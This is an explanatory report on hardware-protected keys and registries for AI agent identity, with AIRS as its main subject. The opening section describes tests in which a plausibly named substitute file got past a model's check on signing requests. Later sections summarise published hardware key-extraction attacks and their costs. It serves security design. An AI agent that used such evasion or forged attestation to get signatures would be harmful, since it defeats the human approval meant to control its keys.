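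The second model's check was easy to evade with a plausible file name. When the user asked for a signature on contract.txt and the attacker substituted appendix_b.txt, the check alone cut the attack's success rate from 90% to zero. When the attacker named the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the check blocked none of the 60 attempts, and 44 succeeded, compared with 45 of 60 without the check.

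Requiring approval reduced the attackers' success rate from 87% on one model and 100% on another to zero. But no person reviewed the requests in these tests. The malicious requests timed out, which the system treats as a refusal, and in the test of legitimate work the software approved the request automatically. The results show that unregistered requests reliably wait for a person, but the tests didn't measure whether that person would spot the malicious ones. The prototype also doesn't limit how many requests a person receives, so it does little to prevent careless approval.

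All of these checks work only if there is no other way to reach the key. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if the version-control program git on the same machine can use the key directly, an agent with command-line access can get signatures through git without passing any check. People's own tools therefore need different keys from the agent's.

A shared TPM can also become overloaded. When 20 agents used one at once, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because the five-minute sessions expired while the agents waited. Sambrook and Sovio intend their system for infrequent, valuable signatures, such as those on software releases and legal documents, rather than for every request an agent makes.

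## How have hardware-protected keys been extracted or forged?

Researchers have copied keys from TPMs, security tokens and enclaves, all of which are designed to prevent copying. The harm depends on which key an attacker gets. Losing one agent's signing key affects only that agent. If a chip maker's product generates weak keys, everyone who bought it is affected. Losing an attestation key is the most serious, because whoever has it can falsely certify that a key stored in an ordinary file is in secure hardware.

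### Keys copied from single devices

An elliptic-curve signature uses a new secret number each time. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found two TPMs whose signing time depended slightly on this number, and calculated private keys by timing many signatures. They needed about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes for an Intel firmware TPM. They needed just under 40,000 signatures for a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics, which was vulnerable even though it had passed an independent security evaluation (Common Criteria, level EAL4+).

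Researchers also recovered a VPN server's key over a network by timing 45,000 logins. An agent's key could be exposed in the same way, because the agent signs a challenge for each service it visits, and a malicious service could time the responses. This leak would not have exposed AIRS's agent keys on TPMs, because they are RSA keys.

Both makers fixed the leak with firmware updates, according to *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023), which describes a different flaw that no update can fix. It affects the firmware TPM in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 desktop and laptop processors. The TPM stores its state on an ordinary flash chip on the motherboard, encrypted with keys derived from a secret in the processor. The researchers briefly disturbed the processor's power supply during startup, which let them run their own code and decrypt the TPM's entire state. A password on the agent's key would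 not have helped, because they read the state directly rather than through the TPM.

With practice, the first attack on a machine took two to three hours. Repeating it on the same machine took about 15 minutes and required only a fresh copy of the flash chip's contents. Jacob and colleagues point out that an attacker could do the slow part before a laptop reaches its buyer.

A dishonest owner could also use this attack. The entire TPM state should include the endorsement seed, and therefore the EK. With the EK in a file, the owner could pass credential activation for an agent key that had never been in a TPM and claim any attributes for it. A registry that accepts each EK only once would still limit this owner to one identity, but a service that checks for hardware without counting devices would accept any number of these keys.

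In 2024, the French security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a leak in Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures. NinjaLab recovered a key from a YubiKey 5 by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. An attacker has to open the YubiKey and may also need its PIN. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. Yubico replaced the code in later YubiKeys, but owners can't update the firmware on older ones.

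### A product line with weak keys

In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University found that an Infineon code library chose the primes for RSA keys from far too small a set. This flaw, called ROCA, let anyone calculate the private key from the public key alone. The affected chips were in TPMs, YubiKey 4 tokens and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

These chips didn't release their keys, and an attestation that the chip had generated a key and would not export it would have been true. The attacker didn't need the device. Every service an agent logs in to has the agent's public key, so any of them could have started the calculation.

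The weak keys have a recognisable pattern, so a service can quickly check a public key for it and refuse any key that matches. Owners needed a firmware update or a new device, and then had to generate new keys, because an update doesn't strengthen existing ones.

### Forged evidence from server processors

Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory before the data leaves the chip. On current Intel and AMD servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so someone who can watch the memory can recognise repeats. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's earlier design for consumer processors didn't have this weakness. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel changed the design to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

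A third attack, WireTap, relies on the same repeats. In all three attacks, the attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory and its slot. WireTap extracts the attestation key of Intel's SGX, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The extraction takes 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM lets the attacker read and change SGX-protected memory, according to Intel (2025). WireTap and Battering RAM both used servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

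TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory used in current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel-certified key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false reports for both SGX enclaves and TDX confidential machines. They also passed off another computer's attestation for an Nvidia processor as their own. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they recovered a signing key from inside a confidential machine, which is where an agent at Ganesan's AL3 would keep its identity key. The attacker must also control the operating system kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but a server's owner can do that.

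AMD and Intel do not plan to fix this because physical attacks are outside what their products are meant to resist, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). *TEE.fail* lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel has also indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, according to Chuang and colleagues.

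*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack that extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD servers with SEV-SNP. The attack needs only software, so it falls within the protection AMD claims to provide.

This seed matters because each AMD processor derives its report-signing key from it by hashing it repeatedly. Older firmware gets a value that has been hashed more times. In a simplified version with firmware numbered from 0 to 255, version 10 gets the seed after 245 hashes. It can hash once more to get version 9's value, but it can't reverse a hash to get version 11's. Somebody who breaks old firmware therefore can't sign as newer firmware, and a service can protect itself by requiring a recent version.

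An attacker who has the root seed can calculate the value for every version, so requiring a recent version doesn't help. Shen and Qin obtained the seed by combining a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021 with missing write protection on the chip's fuses, which store permanent settings. The attack requires full control of the server, including its firmware, which anyone who buys a used server has but a customer who rents a virtual machine doesn't.

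### Why a lost attestation key undermines a tier

Suppose a service admits only agents at AL3. An attacker buys one server, extracts its attestation key and uses it to sign evidence that ten thousand agent keys are in enclaves, when they are actually in files on ordinary computers. The service admits all of these agents because it can't distinguish them from honest ones. This weakens the honest agents' evidence too, since it now shows only that either a key is in an enclave or somebody with an extracted attestation key claimed it was. Stealing one agent's key doesn't weaken the evidence for other agents in this way.

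A service can limit the damage when the evidence identifies the processor, because ten thousand agents on one server would look suspicious and the service could block that processor. It can't do this with reports signed by AMD's operator-level key, which identify only the cloud operator. Security tokens carry a similar risk because a maker may install the same attestation key in many of them. Anyone who extracted that key could certify software keys under invented serial numbers, and AIRS would count each number as a separate device.

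Evidence from a machine known to be in a large cloud remains useful, because the cloud's customers can't attach an interposer to its servers. Chuang and colleagues report that some projects now check that a processor is in a known cloud, or accept only listed processors. These projects must trust whoever guards the data center, although many of them adopted enclaves to avoid having to do so.

### What extraction costs

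In the April email draft that accompanies AIRS, Drake estimates that extracting a key from a TPM or PIV token costs $50,000 to $200,000 per chip. The draft gives no source for this figure, and most of the published attacks cost far less.

| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | Fix for existing devices | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | The public key | $20,000–$40,000 of computing per 2048-bit key | Firmware update or replacement, then new keys | Masaryk University team |
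| TPM-FAIL | Timed signatures, sometimes over a network | Computer time | Firmware update | Moghimi and colleagues |
| faulTPM | The opened computer | Under $200 | None | Jacob and colleagues |
| EUCLEAK | The opened token | About €10,000 of equipment | None for YubiKeys | NinjaLab |
| WireTap | The server's memory slots | Under $1,000 | None planned | SecurityWeek |
| Battering RAM | The server's memory slots | Under €50 | None possible in software | KU Leuven, SecurityWeek |
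| TEE.fail | The server's memory slots and its operating system | Under $1,000 | None planned | Chuang and colleagues |
| Milan root seed | Full software control of the server | Computer time | None once someone has the seed | Shen and Qin |

Drake's estimate covers TPMs and tokens, which are the subject of the first four rows. For AMD's firmware TPM, even the low end of the estimate is about 250 times the $200 cost of the equipment. Unlike the $200, the estimate includes expertise, but Jacob and colleagues published their tools, so the next attacker needs much less of it. Most of the equipment can also be reused on other machines.

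The estimate may still be right for a recent discrete chip without a known flaw, where an attacker would have to find a new attack. It is less accurate for the cost of repeating a published attack. Similarly, for enclaves, earlier work had put the cost of a memory interposer at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built one from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

Drake adds that an attacker could use an extracted key to impersonate only one hardware identity. This is true of an agent's own key, and of an endorsement key if a registry accepts each one only once, but not of an attestation key that many tokens share.

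### Should firmware and discrete TPMs share a tier?

AIRS puts both kinds of TPM in its sovereign tier and credits them with "strong extraction resistance", which is wrong for the firmware TPMs in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. Jacob and colleagues recommend discrete TPMs for private keys because, as of 2023, they knew of no attack that had copied a discrete TPM's whole state. Attackers have long been able to read data on the wires between a discrete TPM and the processor, but this reveals only what the TPM sends out, such as a disk encryption key, and the TPM never sends out an agent's private key.

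A newer attack on firmware TPMs resets their count of wrong PIN guesses. The count is stored on the motherboard's flash chip, so an attacker can reset it by restoring an older copy of the chip's contents. Newer computers are supposed to detect this with a counter that only goes up. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's controller doesn't check whether the counter has increased, and that flash chips from Winbond can leak the key that protects the counter. On an AMD laptop, the researchers' setup could try every four-digit Windows Hello PIN in 40 hours instead of 69 days. On an Intel laptop with a Winbond chip, they cut the time for a six-digit disk encryption PIN from 19 years to 20 days.

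This attack lets a thief use the keys behind the PIN without copying them. It matters less for an unattended agent, because the agent's computer usually stores the PIN. None of the companies involved has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft now recommends Hello PINs of at least six digits.

Discrete chips also have a poor record. ROCA and TPM-FAIL both affected them, and NinjaLab warned that EUCLEAK extends to Infineon's TPMs. Firmware TPMs differ too. Intel, for example, has added circuits that detect the kind of power disturbance used against AMD. A rule that always preferred discrete chips would rank an old Infineon TPM with keys vulnerable to ROCA above a patched Intel firmware TPM.

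A single tier for both kinds of TPM is reasonable for counting devices, because the registry counts them the same way. But to judge how well a TPM resists copying, a service needs to know its maker, model and firmware version. A registrar can read the maker and model from the EK certificate, but the service receives only the tier's name in the AIRS token.

### How a service learns of a break

Attestation evidence does not show whether a machine's key can be extracted. TEE.fail extracted the key from a machine that still had Intel's best status. A service, or the registrar it relies on, therefore has to follow hardware makers' security bulletins and published research, and change what it accepts in response.

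Services may not learn of an exploit for months. Shen and Qin reported their first exploit to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. During those 18 weeks, services could not have known that someone could run their own code on the security processor. AMD's 2021 bulletin about the underlying flaw had given no technical details, so readers couldn't have judged how serious it was.

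If a maker fixes the flaw, a checker that sees the firmware version can refuse devices running older firmware. This doesn't work when the maker regards the attack as out of scope and releases no fix. The last resort is to remove the maker's root from the list of accepted roots, which also excludes its unaffected products. Drake's email draft deliberately omits a real-time check for revoked devices because the check would delay every message.

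### How AIRS withdraws a tier

Under revision 05 of AIRS, when the governance authority retires a maker's root in the ordinary way, the change normally applies only to future enrolments. In an emergency, the authority can declare existing evidence unsafe, and the registry then marks the affected keys as no longer qualified for their tier. The agents keep their identifiers and history, and Drake allows them to continue using their keys to manage the identity, but they can't claim the tier again until the keys requalify.

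This is fair to honest agents, because a forum that has dealt with an agent for two years doesn't have to treat it as a stranger when a chip maker makes a mistake. An agent that has already enrolled a second device from another maker can switch to it and keep its tier. An agent without a second device can add a new one, but it can't fall back to a software key, since AIRS doesn't allow downgrades.

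The arrangement is weaker if thieves may already have copied the keys. Drake bars a key from managing an identity only when that key is known to be compromised, and after a break like ROCA, nobody knows which keys attackers have calculated. A thief could use a copied key to enrol a new device and disable the owner's, and the owner would have no way to regain control. An optional lock called the sponsor hold would help. While it is on, the registry accepts such changes only after the agent's registrar releases them, which gives the owner time to object.

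Updating the TPM's firmware doesn't solve the problem either. The TPM would normally derive the same agent key as before, which may already have leaked. If the update changed how the TPM derives keys, AIRS would reject the new key. In both cases the owner needs another device.

Drake leaves the emergency removal procedure to a separate governance document, and the authority that would declare an emergency does not exist yet. Until it does, each registrar and service has to decide for itself when to stop trusting a chip maker's evidence.

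## Does requiring hardware limit how many identities one party can create?

An email service has more reason to worry about one party running ten thousand agents than about somebody copying one agent's key, because blocking one of the ten thousand achieves little. Requiring hardware could help if each device can back only one identity, since each new identity would then add the cost of another device. Whether that stops an attack depends on the price of a device and on what the attacker earns from each identity.

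### What an identity costs

In the April email draft, Drake puts the cost of a hardware-backed identity at $20 to $2,000. The low end covers only the device, while the high end includes a computer to use it with. The draft compares this with other checks:

| Check | Cost per identity | Cost of a million identities |
|---|---|---|
| Email address only | About $0 | About $0 |
| Phone number | $0.01–$0.10 | $10,000–$100,000 |
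| Domain name with signed email | $1–$10 | $1 million–$10 million |
| Hardware attestation | $20–$2,000 | $20 million–$2 billion |

Drake argues that the critical difference comes after a service flags an identity, because the flagged device is spoiled for good. But a spammer also has to replace a blocked phone number, so the difference is only that a device costs more to replace.

The draft gives no source for the $20 figure, which looks too low for security tokens and too high for TPMs. Yubico's cheapest keys, which sold for under $30 in 2025, don't support PIV, so they wouldn't qualify for AIRS's portable tier. Yubico's keys with PIV cost about $50 or more. A bare TPM chip sells for a few dollars in bulk. AIRS checks the TPM and not the computer around it, so an attacker with some skill in electronics might connect many chips to one cheap board.

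The purchase price also overstates the attacker's cost if the hardware can be resold. AIRS never accepts a TPM for a second identity, but the laptop still works, and most buyers have no interest in AIRS. An attacker who buys used laptops for $200 and resells them for $180 pays $20 per identity. A company that already owns 20,000 computers pays nothing extra to use their TPMs.

### When an attack still pays

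Let c be the cost of a device and v the profit an attacker makes from one identity before services block it. With N identities, the attacker nets N × (v − c), so the attack is profitable only if v exceeds c. The numbers in the following two examples are invented.

Suppose each of a spammer's identities sends 10,000 messages before it is blocked, one message in 100,000 leads to a sale, and each sale earns $30. Then each identity earns 10,000 ÷ 100,000 × $30, so v is $3, and 100,000 identities earn $300,000. Software keys for those identities are free, but a $50 token for each would cost $5 million. Even $5 chips would cost $500,000, making the attack unprofitable.

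Now suppose a fraudster sends fake invoices. Each identity contacts 20 companies, one company in 500 pays, and a payment earns $15,000. Then v is 20 ÷ 500 × $15,000, or $600. The fraudster makes $550 on average for each $50 token, so requiring a token does little to deter the fraud. Only a device that cost more than $600 would make this attack unprofitable.

A service can also reduce v by limiting how much new identities can do. In the spam example, a spammer recovers the price of a $50 token after about 167,000 messages and that of a $5 chip after about 17,000. If the service limits each new identity to 1,000 messages a day, it has more than two weeks to catch the spammer before even the chip pays for itself.

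The cost per day is also much lower for honest agents. An agent that uses a $50 token for three years pays about five cents a day, while a spammer whose identity lasts one day pays the full $50. This is the best argument for a hardware requirement, but it applies only to attackers who use up identities quickly.

### What the count depends on

One identity per device is a rule that registrars and the registry have to enforce. It needs four things:

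- **One accepted key per device.** Otherwise, a TPM with several certified Endorsement Keys could get several identities. Authenticated creation, which Drake's registrar doesn't use yet, is meant to prevent this.
- **Permanent reservations.** If the registry released devices, a spammer could retire a blocked identity and enrol the same device again.
- **Honest registrars.** A dishonest one could enrol software keys under invented device fingerprints.
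- **A shared index of used devices.** Otherwise, one device can get an identity from each registrar.

A dishonest registrar does the most damage because it can invent unlimited fingerprints at no cost, whereas extra keys only double or triple the number of identities. Drake relies on accreditation and audits to deter this. The draft also requires the registry to limit how fast registrars add records, which is meant to protect storage but would also slow a forger.

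The April email draft deliberately has no shared index. Any organisation with a domain name could issue identities, and one device could enrol with several issuers. If a mail server accepted 50 issuers, one device could have 50 identities there. Drake called this "trivially detectable", because the same fingerprint would appear under several identities.

That is true only when messages carry the fingerprint. The draft also has a privacy mode, in which the issuer signs a token for each message. The token can show that the sender is in the sovereign tier while hiding the fingerprint and the agent's identity. A recipient can't tell from the token whether a thousand messages came from one device or a thousand. Only the issuer can limit how much each device sends, so the recipient has to trust the issuer to do so.

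### One index for everyone

Revision 05 of AIRS uses a single global registry to prevent a device from getting a separate identity from each issuer. Every registrar submits fingerprints to the same index, which rejects any device that already backs another identity. If a competing registry existed, each device could get a second identity there.

Drake acknowledges that this concentrates risk in one organisation. If the index is down, nobody can safely enrol a new device. If it leaks, it reveals which devices belong to which agents, so the draft requires the operator to encrypt the fingerprints. Restoring an old backup is also dangerous, because devices enrolled since it was made would look unused. The operator must check the backup against the registrars' records and suspend changes if it can't account for every device.

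Mistakes in the index are permanent too. If a registrar reserves a TPM for the wrong key, the TPM's owner can never enrol it, because releasing reservations on request would let spammers reuse devices.

The proposed safeguards are public specifications, escrowed copies of the data, and a governance authority that can replace the operator. No role may erase an identity or give it to someone else. Until the authority exists, an interim operator is supposed to run the registry under published rules. Drake's draft reference registry is online and can create records and check for duplicates, but it can't yet process a change of device.

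### Hijacked machines

An attacker who takes over other people's computers doesn't have to buy devices. Drake concedes that a botnet of 10,000 compromised machines yields 10,000 hardware-backed identities, but points out that software keys would allow millions. Requiring hardware therefore still limits the attacker, but c becomes the cost of infecting a computer, or of renting one that somebody else has infected, which may be far below $20. The attacker also typically needs administrator rights to enroll a machine's TPM, though perhaps not to sign with it afterwards.

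The rule of one identity per device also hurts the owner of a computer whose TPM an attacker has used to create an identity. AIRS permanently ties the TPM to that identity, so the owner can't use the TPM to create a new one. At most, the owner could recreate the same key and take over the attacker's identity, along with its record of spam.

### Why vTPMs and enclaves don't limit numbers

A vTPM or an enclave does little to limit how many identities one party can create, however well it guards each key, because another key costs little. A cloud customer can start a machine, enrol its vTPM, delete the machine and start another. If a small machine costs one cent an hour, again an illustrative figure, keeping an identity for a day costs 24 cents, so the spammer who earns $3 per identity makes a profit again. The owner of a device with an enclave can also erase the enclave's key and generate another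 as often as they like.

Drake mentions two modest deterrents for vTPMs: they take longer to create than software keys, and discarding one means losing its reputation. Neither would matter to a spammer who expects each identity to last a day. The email draft therefore tells mail servers to apply much stricter reputation thresholds to virtual hardware and allows them to reject it.

### Many honest agents on one server

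A limit on identities per device also affects operators who have good reasons to run many agents. For example, a company might run 2,000 customer-service agents on a server with one TPM, which in AIRS normally supports only one sovereign identity.

Buying a $50 token for each of the other 1,999 agents would cost the company about $100,000. Somebody would also have to connect them all, and a USB controller can address only 127 devices. The company could instead give each agent a vTPM and accept a lower tier, which some services may refuse.

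Alternatively, all 2,000 agents could share the one sovereign identity. Services would treat them as a single agent, so they would share one rate limit and one reputation. Drake regards shared reputation as an advantage because it gives whoever runs the server a reason to police its tenants. This makes sense when one company controls all the agents, but it is unfair to a hosting firm's customers, who can't supervise each other.

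Sharing a TPM is also slow. An AIRS token works only with a signature from the key that qualified the agent for its tier, so each web request may need a signature from the TPM. Sambrook and Sovio reported 341 milliseconds per signature for one TPM. At that speed, the 2,000 agents could together make about three signed requests a second. Drake recommends mutual TLS for busy connections because one signature covers a whole connection, but the current registrar doesn't offer it.

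A hardware requirement can therefore be a bigger burden for this company than for a fraudster with 20 laptops. The requirement limits identities per device, which is only a rough substitute for limiting the harm one party can do.

### Other ways to limit numbers

A deposit deters attackers by the same arithmetic as the cost of a device. An operator might deposit $50 for each agent and get it back after a year without abuse. An attacker would lose the money, so the attack would be profitable only if v exceeded the deposit. The service chooses the amount, so it could ask for $1,000 where fraud earns $600 per identity. Honest operators would lose only the use of the money for a year. However, somebody has to hold the deposits and decide what counts as abuse, and a wrong decision would cost an honest operator money.

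Another approach is to count the people behind the agents. In *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, Beyer (2026) argues that existing systems authenticate software but don't verifiably connect it to the human who authorised it. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for groups of agents, requires every agent to have a human sponsor. It also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, based on the agent's behaviour.

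A sponsor requirement limits how many agents one party can create only if someone verifies the sponsors and caps the number of agents per sponsor. Microsoft's draft requires neither. The mandatory field is an email address, which must contain an @ sign. The draft recommends verification only for agents that score above the standard tier. A new agent starts with a score of 500, which by default is enough for most actions, so one person with a free email address could register a thousand agents that can all take those actions.

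The draft does let an agent set a ceiling on the score of a sub-agent it creates, and that ceiling can't exceed the parent's own. Microsoft presents this as protection against "trust washing", in which an agent creates sub-agents to get a better score than its own. But the rule compares ceilings, not current scores, so an agent whose score had fallen to 350 under a ceiling of 600 could create a sub-agent that starts at 500. The rule also doesn't limit how many sub-agents an agent creates, or stop somebody from registering new agents directly.

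Score decay puts some limit on stockpiling identities. By default, an agent without positive feedback loses two points an hour, so an unused one falls from 500 to 300 in 100 hours. Below 300, it loses its credentials. An attacker therefore has to keep every stockpiled identity active, whereas security tokens still work after years of disuse.

A service could add the missing cap on agents per sponsor, because Microsoft's draft requires registries to be able to list every agent with the same sponsor. This would suit the company with 2,000 agents, because the service could verify the sponsor and raise the company's limit without anyone buying hardware. An attacker would then have to pay for a false or stolen human identity instead of a device.

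## How does a service check an agent's tier and enforce a minimum?

Suppose a package registry, a site where developers publish software, accepts releases only from agents whose keys are stored in hardware. When an agent connects, the registry can check where the agent's key is stored by examining the hardware maker's evidence itself, or by accepting a signed statement from a registrar or identity provider that has already examined it.

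### Checking directly or delegating

A service can check an agent's tier directly by following the device's certificates to a manufacturer's root certificate on the service's own list. This is easiest with a PIV token, because the agent can send the token's attestation with its first request and then sign one challenge. With a TPM, the service must first run an exchange such as credential activation.

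A mail server can't do that because it receives only one message. For TPMs, the direct mode of Drake's April email draft therefore normally has an issuer run the exchange beforehand and sign a certificate for the agent's key. The agent may sign this certificate itself instead, but mail servers should then treat the key's link to the chip as unverified.

The RATS architecture names two ways of passing evidence along. In the passport model, the agent sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and presents that result to services. AIRS tokens work this way. In the background-check model, the agent gives its evidence to the service, which asks a verifier about it. A service that checks the evidence directly acts as its own verifier.

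*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the IETF's attestation working group, lists three drawbacks of background checks. Many services may ask the verifier about the same evidence, each service has to wait for an answer, and each sees evidence that the agent's owner may consider private. A service that verifies the evidence itself avoids the wait for an outside verifier but still sees all the evidence. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) warns that a malicious service could demand attestation to collect device fingerprints and other stable identifiers.

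An AIRS token hides the device's fingerprint but does little for the agent's privacy, because the agent has the same permanent identifier at every service.

| | Direct check | Registrar's token |
|---|---|---|
| What the service maintains | A list of makers' roots, code for each kind of evidence, and a watch on security bulletins | A list of acceptable registrars and a way to fetch their current keys |
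| Whom it trusts | The makers and the firmware's authors | The same parties, plus the registrar and the registry |
| What it learns about the device | Maker and model, sometimes firmware version | The tier's name |
| Which reused devices it can spot | Those used by several of its own agents | Those already enrolled through any registrar, in the top two tiers |

Using the token is much less work than the direct check for a service that handles requests from strangers' agents on many kinds of hardware. The direct check is better when a service needs details that the tier omits, such as whether a TPM comes from a product line with a known flaw.

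### Choosing which registrars to believe

Drake's revision 05 of AIRS calls trusting a registrar's hardware tier a "substantive relying-party trust decision". It suggests that a service look at the registrar's audits, past incidents, jurisdiction and legal accountability. The service may accept some accredited registrars and refuse others.

The tier check depends as much on the registrar keeping its signing key secret as on the registrar being honest. Anyone who stole the key could issue tokens for any agent that registrar sponsors and put any tier in them. The thief could also name a software key in the token as the one that signs requests, so the agents' own hardware would give no protection. AIRS limits the damage to that registrar's agents, because services have to check which registrar is responsible for each agent.

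If the governance authority suspends a registrar, that registrar's agents have no authorised issuer until they move to another one. Until then, services that follow the rules would refuse them, even if nothing is wrong with their keys.

### One request under AIRS

Suppose an agent wants to publish a package. It first signs a fresh challenge from its registrar with its TPM key, and the registrar returns an access token. The fields that matter here are:

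| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| iss | The registrar that issued the token |
| sub | The agent's permanent identifier |
| aud | The service the token is for |
| exp | The time the token expires |
| cnf | The public key that must verify the agent's requests |
| trust_tier | The tier of the key the agent logged in with |

The agent sends its request to the package registry with the token and a signature made with the same TPM key. The service then takes these steps:

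1. It looks up the agent's identifier in the AIRS registry to find the agent's current authorised issuer. If the issuer named in the token is different, the service refuses the request.
2. It downloads the issuer's published settings, confirms that they name the same issuer, and gets the issuer's public keys. With these it checks the token's signature. It also checks that the token is addressed to this service and has not expired.
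3. It reads trust_tier, which in this case is "sovereign".
4. It checks the request's signature with the public key in cnf. It also confirms that the signature is recent and that nobody has used it before.
5. It compares the tier with its own rule for publishing packages.

The lookup in step 1 prevents a simple forgery. Anyone can run a server that issues tokens in the name of a well-known sovereign agent. If the service followed the token's iss field to that server, it would find the forger's public key there, and the signature would verify.

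Drake currently runs both the only listed registrar and the reference registry, so an intruder who took over Drake's systems might be able to change both. The lookup will be a stronger check when different organisations run them.

Drake also reserves a "test" namespace for identifiers used in development. These carry no assurance, so a service must refuse them even if the token is marked "sovereign".

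### How the token is tied to the key

Step 4 makes the token sender-constrained. The registrar's signature covers the public key in cnf, so a thief who copies the token can't substitute another key, and can't sign a new request without the agent's private key. A service that skips this check is accepting a bearer token, and Drake forbids the service to claim that the agent proved control of its identity.

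Under AIRS, the request's signature covers the method (such as POST), the complete web address, the token and a hash of the request's content. A DPoP proof doesn't cover the content or the part of the address after the question mark. If an address ended in "?package=alpha", somebody who could alter the request at a proxy could change "alpha" to "beta", and the DPoP proof would still verify but the AIRS signature would fail.

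Each signature also includes the time and a random number. By default, a service rejects a signature if it is more than 60 seconds old, with a small allowance for clock differences, or if the service has already seen its random number in that period. The service therefore has to store each number for only about a minute, which means holding roughly 6,000 numbers at 100 requests a second.

As with DPoP, malware could create signatures in advance with future timestamps unless the service chooses the random number. Drake recommends that the service do so for important operations. Each signature covers only one token, though, and becomes useless when that token expires.

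Mutual TLS is the alternative for long-lived connections. The agent signs once while setting up the encrypted connection, and the token contains a hash of the certificate the agent used. This doesn't work if a proxy ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the server that checks the token. It can also fail with a TPM's restricted key, because such a key signs only data that the TPM itself has hashed, and some TLS software can't have the TPM do the hashing.

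Part of this is already running. According to Drake, the registrar 1id.com refuses to issue a token without a cnf key, and both its interface and MailPal.com's accept a token only with a signature from that key. The draft's only details on the chat platform geek.au are that it verifies tokens and displays the tier.

None of these checks would reveal a copied key, since a clone of the agent's vTPM can sign with its own new random numbers. Ganesan's design adds a counter that must rise with every login. Suppose somebody clones an agent when its counter is at 500. The original logs in with 501, and when the clone later sends 501, the service revokes the credential. A thief could still use the clone undetected until the original next logged in. An honest operator who restored an old snapshot would also trigger the revocation.

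### A rule that lists the accepted tiers

The service can now apply its minimum. A rule in pseudocode might look like this, with invented operations:

```
accepted = {
  "read":             {sovereign, portable, enclave, virtual, declared},
  "claim_free_trial": {sovereign, portable},
  "publish":          {sovereign, portable, virtual}
}

function decide(operation, token, request):
  if token.iss != registry_issuer(token.sub):      return REFUSE
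  if token.iss not in trusted_registrars:          return REFUSE
  if not valid_token(token):                       return REFUSE
  if not signed_with(request, token.cnf):          return REFUSE
  if operation not in accepted:                    return REFUSE
  if token.trust_tier not in accepted[operation]:  return REFUSE
  return ALLOW
```

This service limits its free trial to the two tiers in which each identity requires another device. For publishing, it guards against copied keys instead. It accepts a vTPM because it trusts the cloud operators involved, but excludes the enclave tier because a registrar may have accepted an enclave key without evidence.

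A numeric minimum can't express the publishing rule, because the AIRS order ranks tiers by scarcity and the rule is about copying. If the five tiers are numbered from 5 for sovereign down to 1 for declared, "at least 2" admits the enclave tier and "at least 4" excludes vTPMs.

Tier numbers are even less reliable when a service accepts agents from several schemes. Level 2 on Ganesan's scale can be a TPM in an ordinary laptop, while tier 2 in InterSAGE is an operating-system keychain. The Agent Name Service, a draft protocol described in IETF's *ANS v2* (2026), has three tiers called Bronze, Silver and Gold. All three require proof that the agent controls a domain name. Silver adds a check against certificate data in the domain's signed records, and Gold adds a public log. An agent could reach Gold with its key in a plain file, so a service that converted these names to numbers would let a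 software key pass a rule meant to require hardware.

A service is safer storing the name of the scale with the name of the tier, for example "AIRS sovereign". If it accepts only the tiers on an explicit list, it also rejects any tier a scheme adds later until someone at the service decides whether to accept it.

### How a minimum can fail

The rule above can be correct and still fail to keep weak keys out. A common cause is a fallback to a weaker key or login method. For example, if the agent's TPM is overloaded, its software might create a key in a file and carry on. If the service lets the agent add this key to its account, or log in with an old API key instead, the agent gets access without meeting the minimum tier.

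AIRS doesn't let a sovereign identity add a software key, because its registry rejects downgrades. The agent's software would have to enrol a new identity in the declared tier, and the token would show that tier, so a service that requires a higher one would reject it. But AIRS has no control over other ways into the service, so the service has to apply the same requirement to API keys, password resets and requests to customer support.

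Ganesan's design also covers services that accept only ordinary tokens. The authenticator would get the tokens through a broker and keep them from the model, but it would record the action at AL1 or lower, even on a machine that otherwise qualifies for AL3.

A service can also check the wrong key's tier. An agent may have several keys, and the AIRS registry's record can include a summary of the strongest active one. A service that relied on this summary, or remembered the tier from the agent's first visit, would treat every login as if it used the strongest key. The trust_tier field avoids this because it describes the key that logged in. The mistake would be fairly small in AIRS, where one identity can't combine keys of different rank. In a scheme that let a TPM key and a software key share an account, the mistake would let an agent meet a TPM minimum while logging in with the software key.

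Another weakness is that an access token can remain valid after the agent's key is disabled. Drake suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. If a thief uses a stolen hardware security token to get an access token at 11:59, and the owner disables the key in the registry at noon, the access token can still work until about 12:04. For operations where five minutes is too long, the service can ask the issuer whether the token is still valid or require a new login.

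Services can easily lengthen this period by accident. If a website checks the AIRS token once and then sets its own 24-hour login cookie, the thief has access for 24 hours, and the cookie is probably a bearer secret too. Drake's draft requires services to check the agent's signature on every authenticated use, which rules this out.

The registrar can issue a new token without re-examining the hardware evidence. A five-minute token shows that the key still responds and that nobody has marked its evidence as unsafe, but the registrar may have last examined the TPM's certificate three years ago.

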